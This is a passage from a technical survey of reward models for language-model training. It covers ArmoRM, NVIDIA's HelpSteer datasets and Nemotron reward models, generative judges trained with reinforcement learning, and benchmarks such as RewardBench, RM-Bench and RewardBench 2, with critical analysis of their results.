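| ArmoRM with fixed weights | 84.9 | 99.4 | 62.3 | 90.2 | 92.5 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo as a judge | 84.2 | 95.3 | 74.3 | 87.2 | 86.9 | 70.9 |
| FsfairX, the starting model | 83.6 | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 74.9 |

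ArmoRM gained 5.4 points over the model it started from and came within 0.3 points of the NVIDIA model, which is more than forty times its size. The gap is this small partly because the overall score includes the prior sets. Averaged over the four main categories alone, the NVIDIA model leads 92.0 to 90.8. ArmoRM scored higher in three of them, but the NVIDIA model did better in Chat Hard, where Starling-RM had also struggled.

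The version with fixed weights used the same nineteen ratings and verbosity penalty but applied a single learned set of weights to every prompt. It scored 1.3 points above FsfairX, the starting model, so the other 4.1 points of ArmoRM's gain came from letting the weights depend on the prompt. On Chat Hard, the fixed-weight version did slightly worse than FsfairX, so the gating network accounts for all of the gain in that category. On Reasoning, more than half of the gain was already present with fixed weights.

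The rest of the gain can't be divided among its possible causes, because the paper includes neither a version of ArmoRM without the verbosity penalty nor an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained further on the same new data. Better data, rather than a better method, could therefore account for some of the gain. For example, the ten sets of pairs include 80,000 pairs from mathematics solutions, which may have helped on Reasoning. Another useful test would replace the nineteen ratings with nineteen arbitrary directions in the backbone's state. If the gating network did about as well with those, the ratings would matter less than the flexibility of the weights.

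Wang and colleagues suggest that ArmoRM could be a cheaper replacement for GPT-4 in many annotation jobs. One benchmark is weak evidence for that, and they acknowledge that they tested only English, only RewardBench and only an 8B backbone. They also didn't train a policy with ArmoRM, so the paper has no evidence on whether the nineteen ratings make a reward model harder to exploit, which was part of the reason for building it.

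Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with other models in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. They trained one small reward model on 80,000 preference pairs and another on HelpSteer2's ratings, then averaged the two scores. They used the average to train a policy with PPO and, separately, to pick the best of up to 405 answers, on prompts unlike the reward models' training data. A larger reward model's scores replaced human judgments. As the averaged score rose, so did the larger model's score, and the combination beat two existing methods for preventing overoptimization. But in best-of-N sampling it did worse than a plain Bradley–Terry model, which the paper attributes to the weaker model trained on ratings. Putting both heads on one backbone and training them together worked best. ArmoRM also draws on both kinds of data, since its backbone was trained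 on pairs before the ratings were fitted, which may be why a simple linear head was enough.

Dorka kept ArmoRM's two-stage design but predicted a spread of possible values for each rating instead of just one. The resulting model scored 91.2 on RewardBench's four main categories, slightly above ArmoRM's 90.8. Developers can also use the spread in reinforcement learning to penalize answers that some raters would probably hate, even when the average rating is fine.

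### Can people read ArmoRM's reasons?

ArmoRM's score is exactly the weighted sum of its ratings, and anyone who runs the model can print both the ratings and the weights. These numbers explain the score only if the ratings measure what their names suggest, and the team's demonstration on the model's download page gives some reason to doubt that they do. The prompt is a request for synonyms of "beautiful", and the answer is a list of nine words. The three largest weights by magnitude are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for UltraFeedback's instruction following.

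The negative weight comes from the verbosity penalty, as in the worked example. The weight on code complexity is stranger, but nothing in the method rules it out. The gating network's training only rewards putting the chosen answer first, so the network can use any rating that helps, whatever its name. A direction that tracks complexity in code may track something different in a list of adjectives. A developer who removed the code complexity rating because it looked irrelevant might well make the model less accurate. A full explanation would also have to include the other sixteen objectives, which each have a weight smaller than 0.079 but together make up much of the total.

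The individual ratings look more sensible in this example. ArmoRM predicted 2.8 for helpfulness (HelpSteer's human raters gave 3), 2.9 for correctness (3), 3.5 for coherence (4), 1.4 for complexity (2) and 1.3 for verbosity (2). All five predictions are too low, by 0.1 to 0.7 points, but those for helpfulness and correctness are close. A single example can't show how typical that is.

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, compared ArmoRM's internals with those of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a reward model with a single score, using about 695 RewardBench pairs for each. The software needs one fixed list of weights to turn the internal state into a score, but ArmoRM's weights change with the prompt. Nadaf's analysis of the internals therefore used the plain average of the nineteen rating directions. The results cover most of ArmoRM but leave out the gating network, which brought most of its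 gain.

Nadaf first measured how early a preference forms by applying the averaged head to the state after each of the 32 layers. In ArmoRM, the gap between the chosen and rejected answers reached half its final size 64% to 78% of the way through the layers, depending on the type of pair. In the Skywork model, this happened at 90% to 93%. The paper attributes the difference to ArmoRM's multi-objective design. But ArmoRM uses FsfairX's backbone unchanged, so the layers can't have adapted to a head that was added later. Measuring FsfairX the same way would show whether the head makes any difference, but the study didn't do this.

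A second experiment compared two ways of finding out which parts of the network matter. Each layer has an attention component and a feed-forward component, 64 in all, and the final state is essentially the sum of their outputs. The first method uses this sum to calculate each component's contribution to the score. The second tests each component's effect directly, by replacing its output on the chosen answer with its output on the rejected answer and measuring the change in score. If the calculated contributions were a good guide to causal effects, the two methods would rank the components similarly. In ArmoRM, the rank correlations were −0.28 for a helpfulness pair, 0.13 for a correctness pair and 0.08 for a safety pair, with an average close to zero. The Skywork model averaged −0.26, so the mismatch isn't peculiar to ArmoRM. Each correlation rests on a single pair, and Nadaf warns against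 reading much into any one of them.

Nadaf also compared the averaged direction with directions for six familiar concepts, including helpfulness, verbosity and confidence, which were estimated by comparing the model's states on contrasting texts. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, none scored above 0.08 in ArmoRM, while all six scored between 0.25 and 0.34 in the Skywork model. So ArmoRM's average direction doesn't correspond to any of the six concepts. This is weaker evidence against the nineteen named ratings, since averaging them could blur directions that are clear on their own. A fairer test would compare each rating with its own concept, such as the HelpSteer verbosity rating with the verbosity direction. The software can extract the nineteen directions separately, but the published concept results use only the average.

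*Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes ArmoRM's interpretability as limited to its predefined objectives. Even if every rating measured the quality it is named for, a low truthfulness rating wouldn't show which claim in the answer is false, and a quality that none of the nineteen objectives covers could affect the score only through ratings for other qualities.

The more practical promise was that developers could correct a bias by changing the weights. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Nadaf tested this by changing ArmoRM's weights and checking whether its preferences, or those of a policy trained on it, shifted as expected. Li (2025), published on the group's website in January 2025, took a different approach to the same problem, using the five human ratings in HelpSteer2 to train decision trees to predict which of two answers a language model would prefer. A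 decision tree reaches its prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions.

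## HelpSteer and the Nemotron models: human ratings and written judgements

Starling-RM learned from GPT-4's rankings, and AI models rated at least half of ArmoRM's training data. The chip maker NVIDIA instead paid people to judge answers, partly for legal reasons, and published the results as the HelpSteer datasets. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that AI providers' terms of use make datasets like Nectar risky for a company. All three datasets below have a CC-BY-4.0 licence, which allows commercial use with credit to the source.

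| | HelpSteer2 (2024) | HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 10,681 prompts with two answers each | 7,118 pairs from HelpSteer2, without ties | 40,476 pairs, including ties |
| Raters | About 1,000 people in the US | The same people | Over 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions |
| Labels | Five ratings per answer, from 0 to 4 | A preference and its strength, with a written reason | A preference and its strength, with a written reason |

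### HelpSteer2 and its raters

The five ratings are helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, the same ones ArmoRM took from the original HelpSteer. Over 95% of the prompts came from ShareGPT, but NVIDIA replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones, mostly from its own models. It also left out code and languages other than English because the raters had no expertise in them.

In the original HelpSteer, one person rated each answer. HelpSteer2 used at least three, and two more if their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points. The team kept the three ratings that agreed best and dropped the prompt if those still differed by more than 2. Altogether, they discarded about half of all ratings. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.791 on weighted Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Clearer instructions probably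 helped, but part of the rise follows automatically from discarding ratings that disagreed. This filtering also means that a reward model trained on HelpSteer2 is trained on few of the answers that people disagree about.

The five ratings differ in reliability. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski compared individual raters with the others who rated the same answer, and found a reliability of 0.62 for helpfulness and 0.63 for correctness, but only 0.44 for verbosity, 0.31 for complexity and 0.26 for coherence. The correctness and helpfulness ratings are also nearly redundant, with a correlation of 0.94.

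Even so, HelpSteer2 produced a more accurate reward model than three other datasets did. Wang, Dong and colleagues trained Llama 3 70B on each dataset separately and measured its accuracy on RewardBench's four main categories. It scored 88.8 with HelpSteer2, 79.1 with Open Assistant, 73.9 with HH-RLHF and 66.1 with the original HelpSteer. The datasets also differed in their prompts and answers, so it's hard to tell how much the extra raters contributed. NVIDIA's own 340-billion-parameter model scored 92.0 when trained on HelpSteer2. This was the Nemotron-4 340B reward model that narrowly beat ArmoRM.

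### Ratings against preferences on the same answers

Like ArmoRM's rating head, those models used regression to predict ratings, while most other developers trained reward models on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. Nobody could say which method was better, because no public dataset had both ratings and preference labels for the same answers, with each kind collected specifically for its training method.

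NVIDIA did have such data, because HelpSteer2's raters had also compared the two answers to each prompt, marking one as "slightly better", "better" or "much better". Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) published these comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. They again kept the three closest labels for each pair, dropped the pair if those labels were more than 2 steps apart, and otherwise averaged them. For example, if four raters gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, the closest three would be −1, 2 and 3, which span 4 steps, so they would drop the pair. They also dropped the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero.

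The comparisons contain some information that the ratings lack. Raters consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs where both answers had the same helpfulness rating.

The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss ignores how strong a preference is, so the team tried two ways of including it. Let $\Delta$ be the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's, and let $m$ be 1, 2 or 3 for the three strengths. The margin loss and the scaled loss are

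$$-\log \sigma(\Delta - m) \qquad \text{and} \qquad -m \log \sigma(\Delta)$$

A pair with $\Delta = 1$ has an ordinary loss of 0.31. If raters called the chosen answer "much better", the margin loss is 2.13 and the scaled loss is 0.94. The margin loss has a large gradient until the gap is well above 3, but scores have no natural unit, so there is no reason "much better" should mean a gap of 3. The scaled loss has the same effect as putting the pair into the dataset three times.

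All the models in the comparison started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

| Training | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 |
| Regression on helpfulness only | 93.0 |
| Bradley–Terry, ordinary loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Bradley–Terry, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated parameters | 94.1 |

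Regression and Bradley–Terry performed about equally well, provided the Bradley–Terry loss accounted for preference strength. Some of RewardBench's categories have only a few hundred pairs, which gives each overall score a margin of error of roughly one point. The 0.3-point difference between the best regression model and the scaled Bradley–Terry model is therefore not meaningful, and the 0.7-point gain from combining them is not much more reliable.

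The combined model became Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward. The team first trained it to predict helpfulness, then continued training with a scaled Bradley–Terry loss. Finally, they extended the parameter change from the second stage in the same direction by a factor of 1.52, chosen after trying nearly thirty values. The resulting model ranked first on RewardBench in October 2024.

NVIDIA's model was weaker on Chat Hard, where it scored 85.7 and a Skywork model scored 91.4. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues traced most of that gap to the labels. The two models were within 2.2 points of each other on the subsets labelled by people, but NVIDIA's was 10.8 to 19.2 points behind on those labelled by GPT-4. The Skywork model's training data included a dataset judged by GPT-4.

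Combining the methods made the scores harder to interpret. On a regression model's scale, 4 means "perfectly helpful" and 0 means "not helpful". After the Bradley–Terry stage, scores on RewardBench ranged from −33.5 to 2.65. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts account for 57% of the variation in this model's scores, which is within the range they found for smaller models. The team recommends regression for filtering a dataset with a fixed cut-off.

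The raters had also written down why they preferred an answer, so the team trained a model to write a rater's justification and then name the better answer. It scored 88.1, while a model trained to name the better answer without any justification scored 90.0, so imitating people's explanations made the judgements worse. The team warned that this result came from only about 6,600 examples of free-form text.

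### HelpSteer3 and judgements learned by trial and error

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) fills the gaps in HelpSteer2 by adding science, code in 14 programming languages and conversations in 13 natural languages other than English. Raters needed a relevant degree for science, software engineering experience for code and fluency in the relevant language for the non-English conversations. They could search the web but not use language models. The rules for handling disagreement stayed the same as in HelpSteer2.

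With this data NVIDIA went back to written judgements, but stopped asking the model to imitate people's reasons. It used reinforcement learning instead. The model reads a conversation and two answers, writes an analysis, and then gives each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 and the pair a ranking from 1 ("response 1 is much better") to 6 ("response 2 is much better"). The reward compares these numbers with the human labels:

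$$R = -100\,F - |p_1 - g_1| - |p_2 - g_2| - |p_r - g_r|$$

$p$ stands for the model's numbers and $g$ for the human ones. The subscripts 1 and 2 refer to the two answers, and the subscript $r$ refers to the ranking. $F$ is 1 if the output breaks the required format and 0 otherwise.

Suppose people scored the two answers 4 and 2 and gave the pair a ranking of 2. A judgement that ends with scores of 4 and 3 and a ranking of 3 earns a reward of −2, and one that ends with scores of 3 and 4 and a ranking of 4 earns −5. The model writes eight judgements for every pair. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. The reward formula does not assess the analysis itself, which changes only because some analyses tend to lead to scores and rankings closer to the human ones.

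NVIDIA adapted this approach from DeepSeek-GRM, a generative reward model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek-GRM also combined rule-based rewards with voting, which pools the model's repeated judgements of the same answers. RM-R1, another open model, writes a list of criteria before it judges. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *RM-OPD* that this kind of training rewards only a correct verdict, so a narrow miss earns the same reward as a bad one. NVIDIA's formula instead gives partial credit.

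Wang, Zeng and colleagues tested both kinds of model on RM-Bench, which includes answers with small errors and misleading style, and on JudgeBench, which pairs a correct answer to a hard problem with an incorrect one. "Voting" in the table means averaging the scores from 32 judgements.

| Model and training data | Backbone | RM-Bench | With voting | JudgeBench | With voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
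| Scoring, English parts | Llama-3.3-70B | 79.9 | | 73.7 | |
| Scoring, multilingual part | Llama-3.3-70B | 82.4 | | 69.4 | |
| Scoring, all parts | Llama-3.3-70B | 78.5 | | 68.9 | |
| Generative, multilingual part | Nemotron-Super-49B | 84.2 | 85.5 | 72.3 | 76.3 |
| Generative, all parts | Nemotron-Super-49B | 82.7 | 84.0 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Generative, all parts | Llama-3.3-70B | 72.5 | | 53.4 | |

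Both new kinds of model clearly improved on the older 70B Nemotron model, which scored 70.7 and 66.9 on these benchmarks. The best generative results beat the best scoring results on both, and the paper concludes from this that writing a critique before scoring makes a reward model more accurate.

The last row makes that conclusion doubtful. With the same backbone and data, the scoring model beat the generative one by 6 points on RM-Bench and more than 15 on JudgeBench. The generative models won only when they started from Nemotron-Super-49B, which NVIDIA had already trained to reason through problems. A written judgement may help only a model that can reason, as the team believes, or that backbone may be better at mathematics and code and would have made a better scoring model too. Training a scoring model on the 49B backbone would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't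 include one.

Reasoning also can't supply facts that a model lacks. In *OPENREWARD*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built pairs of long answers to questions about Wikipedia topics, science and medicine. A language model wrote one answer with the source document and the other without it, and the answer written with the document counted as better. RM-R1 with 7 billion parameters picked the better answer 54% of the time and a Skywork scoring model 49%, both close to guessing. Further training on 27,000 such pairs raised RM-R1 to 68%. A model of the same size that had learned to call search tools before judging reached 91%. The test pairs were made the same way as the training pairs, which inflates the 68% and 91% scores but not the gap between them.

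### What a written judgement costs

A scoring model reads an answer once, which takes about as much computing as generating a single token, while a generative model may write hundreds of tokens. Wang, Zeng and colleagues put the difference at more than 100 times for one judgement, and voting multiplies that by 32. Training on all of HelpSteer3 took 30 machine-hours for the scoring model and 3,264 for the generative one, on machines with eight H100 chips each. In May 2025 the team considered generative models much less practical for reinforcement learning, where a reward model has to grade huge numbers of answers.

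By December 2025, NVIDIA had turned Qwen3-235B, a large reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, into a generative reward model and used it to train a much smaller chat model, as *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes. At each step the chat model wrote 16 answers to each of 128 prompts. Comparing every pair of answers would have taken 120 judgements per prompt, so NVIDIA arranged the answers in a ring and compared each with the next, which took 16. Each answer appeared in two comparisons, once in first position and once in second, and its reward was the average of its two helpfulness scores.

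If both answers in a comparison get the same helpfulness score, the ranking breaks the tie. The preferred answer gains the distance between the ranking and 3.5, the midpoint of the scale, and the other loses the same amount. For example, if two answers both score 4 and the ranking is 2, their scores become 5.5 and 2.5. An answer's reward therefore depends partly on its neighbours in the ring. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that NVIDIA later went back to comparing all pairs to get a better training signal, which requires 7.5 times as many judgements for 16 answers.

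*Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA model that uses more computing to make a second pass over the answers, checking possible problems found in the first. NVIDIA released versions with 8 and 14 billion parameters. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) saves computing by skipping the written reasoning when the model is already confident.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the verdict

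A reward based only on final numbers can reinforce a bad analysis that happens to produce the right numbers. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) addresses this with the raters' written reasons in HelpSteer3, the same kind of text that had made NVIDIA's models worse in 2024. The method turns each reason into a checklist of points, and the reward model gets a higher reward when its own analysis covers them. This worked better than training on verdicts alone, with especially large gains on code. Rewarding only the analysis failed because the model then gave verdicts that contradicted it.

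Su and colleagues found a different problem when one model has to judge several kinds of answer. Training a 7B generative model on mathematics raised its accuracy in that domain from 86.6% to 96.4%, but adding code and then safety lowered it to 92.6%. They instead train a specialist for each domain and one general model that learns from all the specialists. The general model writes a judgement, and the relevant specialist rates it token by token, so the feedback covers the analysis as well as the verdict. Averaged over eight benchmarks, this gave a relative improvement of about 5% over mixed training.

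### Rubrics and written guides

A judge can also be given its criteria. *RLBFF* (2025), another NVIDIA project, turns human feedback into yes-or-no principles and trains reward models to decide whether a response satisfies them. Users can then choose the principles that matter for their task, which a Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow.

A popular alternative is to have a language model write a fresh rubric for every prompt. Yue, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rubrics*, found that this often backfires. They compared it with plain judging and with a reusable guide, a page or so of instructions for a whole domain. A strong model drafts several guides from 100 labelled examples, and the one that works best on those examples is kept. These are the results on RewardBench 2:

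| Judge | Plain | Own rubric for each prompt | Reusable guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | 50.6 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3 | 68.7 | 86.8 |
| Rubric-ARM-8B | 62.0 | 60.8 | 75.4 |

Rubric-ARM-8B, from 2026, is a pair of models, one trained to write rubrics and the other to judge by them. Even its judge did slightly better without the rubrics. The main problem is that a rubric written from the prompt alone can miss what separates the two answers. In a sample of Qwen3-8B's failures, 34% involved missing criteria and 24% involved rigid or irrelevant criteria. Rubric-ARM's rubrics raised Qwen3-8B's score on precise instructions from 30% to 39% but lowered its score on safety from 70% to 41%.

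The gains from guides are large, but some may be specific to the benchmark. The 100 examples and the test questions came from the same domains of the same benchmark, so a guide can include that benchmark's conventions, such as when a refusal counts as the better answer. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's safety score rose from 68% to 96%. A developer with a settled policy and 100 labelled examples may want exactly that kind of fitting.

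### Which kind leads in 2026

Most of the new work in 2026 is on generative reward models, though it is too early to say that they have replaced scoring models. NVIDIA now uses generative models to train its chat models. Its released models include a 49B generative reward model and the 14B two-pass model, which *RubricBench* (2026) lists beside older scoring models such as ArmoRM.

The best evidence against it is *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle differing preferences. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a scoring model, got 70.0% of pairs right. The best generative result was 69.8%, from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters that ranked all the answers together. The two were also nearly equal at picking the best of several answers, at 49.2% and 49.3%. The scoring model's rankings were far more consistent, at 58% compared with 16%.

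The large Qwen3 model, however, was an ordinary language model prompted to judge, without the reinforcement learning NVIDIA used to train its own 235B judge. The result suggests that a good 8B scoring model can match a prompted judge almost thirty times its size, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Large models trained to judge may well be more accurate than either, but NVIDIA's comparison changed both the backbone and the method, so it can't settle the question.

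## RewardBench and the tests that followed it

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from RewardBench, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and academic partners published in March 2024. Until then, developers mostly tested reward models on held-out pairs from older preference datasets. Disagreement between raters limited accuracy on those pairs to roughly 60% to 70%, and newer datasets such as Nectar and UltraFeedback had no test set. Lambert and colleagues instead looked for pairs in which one answer is worse for a reason people can check, such as a bug or a wrong fact, so a good reward model should get all of them right.

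### Where RewardBench's pairs came from

RewardBench took most of its prompts and answers from existing benchmarks and paired the answers so that their origin determined which one was labeled as better. People then verified the pairs. The finished benchmark had 2,985 pairs in four categories.

| Category | Pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a strong model, or rated 9 or 10 on MT-Bench | From a weaker model, or rated 5 or lower |
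| Chat Hard | 456 | Mostly a plain answer to the prompt | Mostly a fluent answer to a slightly different prompt |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal of a harmful request, or a real answer to a harmless one that sounds dangerous | The reverse |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct code, or a correct mathematics solution | Code with a bug, or a wrong solution |

Pairing answers by origin can leave clues unrelated to quality. In the easiest part of Chat, the chosen answers come from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected ones from Alpaca 7B, a small early chat model. The leaderboard's notes on Hugging Face give average lengths of 2,283 and 646 characters, prompt included, so a model that preferred longer answers would do well there. It would do badly in the largest part of Chat Hard, where the chosen texts average 287 characters and the rejected ones 712. In the mathematics pairs, people wrote the correct solutions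 and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a reward model could succeed by recognizing human writing. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that RewardBench's developers acknowledged possible spurious correlations in Reasoning.

The prior sets contain about 17,200 pairs from four older datasets. Lambert and colleagues gave them half weight because their labels are noisy and their tasks poorly defined. The lower weight also reduced the advantage of models trained on those datasets' public training data.

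### The weighted average, and why ArmoRM has two scores

Within Chat, Chat Hard and Safety, every pair counts equally. Reasoning has 984 code pairs and only 447 mathematics pairs, so each mathematics pair counts 2.2 times as much, which gives the two subjects equal weight. The overall score then averages the categories. For ArmoRM, this gives

$$\frac{96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 \times 74.3}{4.5} = \frac{400.35}{4.5} = 89.0$$

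Later tables list ArmoRM at 90.4, although the model hadn't changed. Most of the difference comes from the prior sets. Some models on the leaderboard had no results for these sets, so their averages covered only the four main categories, where scores are usually higher. In *Separate Scores*, a discussion on the leaderboard's page, ArmoRM's lead author, Haoxiang-Wang, pointed out that ArmoRM therefore ranked below an NVIDIA model with 89.0, even though ArmoRM averaged 90.8 on the four main categories. Ai2 then left the prior sets out by default.

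The remaining 0.4 points probably come from a bug. Safety includes 154 XSTest prompts that a model should refuse and 250 that it should answer. The leaderboard's code had these two counts swapped until Nathan Lambert's *Update src/constants.py* corrected them on 9 September 2024, so the old Safety score gave refusals too much weight. An overall score of 90.4 implies that ArmoRM's Safety score fell from 92.2 to about 90.6. The correction would cause that drop if the model was about 12 points more accurate on the prompts it should refuse than on those it should answer.

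Both versions remained in use. *Skywork-Reward* (October 2024) still lists ArmoRM at 90.8, with the old Safety score. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) lists an older model, Tulu 2 70B, with a new Safety score but unchanged scores in the other three categories, which fits the corrected counts. Starling-RM-34B's score is harder to explain. It fell from 81.4 to 80.8 in later tables, although the two changes together would have raised it to about 82.6. Small differences between RewardBench scores from different papers may therefore not reflect any difference between the models.

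### RM-Bench: the same content in three styles

RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can tell a correct answer from one with a small error, sometimes a change of only a few words, when style gets in the way. Each answer starts out detailed and formatted with Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bold text and lists. A language model rewrites it as detailed plain text and as a short, concise answer. As Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, explain, pairing every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons, which fall into three conditions:

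| | Wrong answer: short | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer: short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct answer: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct answer: detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

The correct answer has the richer style in the Easy condition, and the wrong answer has it in the Hard condition. A reward model that scored answers only on richness of style would get 100% on Easy, 50% on Normal and 0% on Hard. Its average would be 50%, the same as random guessing, so the three separate scores are more informative than the average.

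*RM-Bench* (2024) reports that ArmoRM scored 80.4 on Easy, 71.5 on Normal and 55.8 on Hard, with an average of 69.2. Its Hard score is only slightly better than chance, but many contemporary models did worse. A Skywork model scored 46.6 on Hard, and a 7B model based on Qwen2 scored 34.5. Both chose correctly about 90% of the time on Easy, so they could often find the right answer only when its style helped.

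A model can also score high on Hard by favouring plainer answers. A 13B Tulu model appears to have done this, since it scored 69.6 on Hard but only 53.6 on Easy. When Wang, Donoway and Murfet reweighted a 9B model's training data, its Hard score rose by 14.2 points and its Easy score fell by 14.0, while the average barely changed.

### Real votes and checkable answers

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), by Frick and colleagues, has two parts. PPE Preference contains the 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes on which Starling-RM did poorly. PPE Correctness uses five benchmarks whose answers a program can check: MATH (competition mathematics), MBPP (short Python programs), MMLU-Pro (a multiple-choice exam), GPQA (graduate-level science) and IFEval (exact instructions, such as a word limit). Language models wrote 32 answers to each prompt, and the label depends only on whether an answer passes the check,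 not on human judgements of quality. Having 32 answers also let Frick and colleagues test whether a reward model picks better answers when it has more to choose from.

JudgeBench also tests correctness, on problems hard enough to challenge the AI judges for which its makers designed it. Its questions come from MMLU-Pro for knowledge, LiveBench for mathematics and reasoning, and LiveCodeBench for programming. These are some of the results that Liu and colleagues report:

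| Model | Average | Knowledge | Reasoning | Math | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as a judge | 59.8 | 50.6 | 54.1 | 75.0 | 59.5 |
| o3-mini (high) as a judge | 86.2 | 67.5 | 89.8 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 80.0 | 76.6 | 75.5 | 89.3 | 78.6 |

OpenAI's o3-mini is a reasoning model, and "high" is its highest reasoning-effort setting. It can work out the solution before it judges, which presumably explains its lead in reasoning and coding. The Skywork model can't write out any reasoning before it scores an answer, yet it did better on knowledge and about as well on mathematics. All the coding scores are multiples of 1/42, which suggests that the test has only 42 coding pairs. One pair would then change a score by 2.4 points, so the coding result is imprecise.

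### RMB: choosing among several answers

RMB covers 49 kinds of task, divided between helpfulness and harmlessness. Besides pairs of answers labelled by GPT-4, it has best-of-N sets, in which the reward model must score the best answer above all the others. This is a stricter test than comparing pairs, and it is closer to how developers use reward models in best-of-N sampling.

Suppose a model gets 80% of pairs right, and each good answer is compared with three worse ones. If all the errors fall on the same prompts, the model picks the best answer 80% of the time. If they are spread out, with at most one per prompt, then 60% of prompts contain an error and the model picks the best answer on only 40%. Pairwise accuracy is 80% in both cases. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scored 66.6 on RMB overall but 58.7 on the best-of-N sets.

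### RewardBench 2

RewardBench and most of its successors reused prompts from public benchmarks that developers also use to test finished chat models. The same prompts can therefore influence both a reward model's score and the results that the score is supposed to predict. In 2025 Malik and colleagues released RewardBench 2. About 70% of its prompts are unpublished questions that people typed into WildChat, a chatbot service that collects conversations with users' consent. The team found no overlap between the prompts and twenty common benchmarks. It kept 1,865 of about 3,000 candidate prompts.

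| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer wrong | How the team verified the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | A factual error | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Breaking an exact instruction, such as ending every sentence with an emoji | A program checked the instruction, and people checked that following it hadn't spoiled the answer |
| Math | 183 | A wrong result | A majority vote among models set the reference answer, and people checked every item |
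| Safety | 450 | Complying with a request that the model should refuse | GPT-4o applied written rubrics, and people checked every item |
| Focus | 495 | Answering a slightly different question | People checked the method but not every item |
| Ties | 102 | Any wrong answer to a question with several right ones | People wrote and checked the items, with help from AI |

Some of these labels are more reliable than others. Those for exact instructions leave little room for error because a program checks them. In Factuality, GPT-4o labelled the answers, and the team kept an item only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the same answer as the most accurate. This removed roughly 30% of the items, but people only spot-checked the rest, so errors that both models missed could remain. Some wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, and others came from models told to insert subtle errors. The ordinary mistakes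 were harder for reward models to detect.

The instruction-following items had a different problem, because it isn't clear whether a poor answer that obeys the instruction should beat an excellent one that ignores it. The team therefore took all four answers to a prompt from the same model, so that their quality would be similar, and dropped the constraints that damaged the writing most. For the other items, it mixed answers from many models, because its experiments showed that reward models slightly favour text from models in the same family as their own backbone.

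According to the paper, each Safety item compares one refusal with three answers that comply. If so, a reward model that always preferred refusals would get nearly all of the items right. Such a model would score poorly on the harmless XSTest prompts in the original RewardBench.

#### One right answer among four

In every RewardBench 2 domain except Ties, the reward model scores one right answer and three wrong ones, and it succeeds only if the right one scores highest. Chance is therefore 25% instead of 50%, which explains part, but not all, of the roughly 20-point drop that Malik and colleagues observed between the two benchmarks. ArmoRM's 90.4 on RewardBench is 81% of the way from chance to a perfect score, while its 66.5 on RewardBench 2 is about 55% of the way, if chance is treated as 25% in every domain, including Ties.

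Malik and colleagues test AI judges in two ways. In one, the judge sees all four answers and picks the best. In the other, it rates each answer separately from 1 to 10, and a tie for first place earns partial credit, such as half a point for a two-way tie. The researchers report the better result because there is no agreed best way to prompt a judge. They found that judges often give several answers the same rating when rating them separately.

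The final score is the unweighted average of the six domains, so the 160 instruction-following prompts count as much as the 495 Focus prompts. A score of 40% on 160 prompts has a margin of error of nearly 8 points.

#### Questions with several right answers

Ties asks questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. A reward model should score all of them above every wrong answer, but it should also have no strong favourite among them. The score combines both requirements. For the second, the gap between right and wrong answers must be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring right answers. Here are two invented models, with only three of the right answers:

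| | Red | Green | Violet | Brown (wrong) | Gap among right answers | Gap between right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 2.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Model B | 7.0 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 0.3 |

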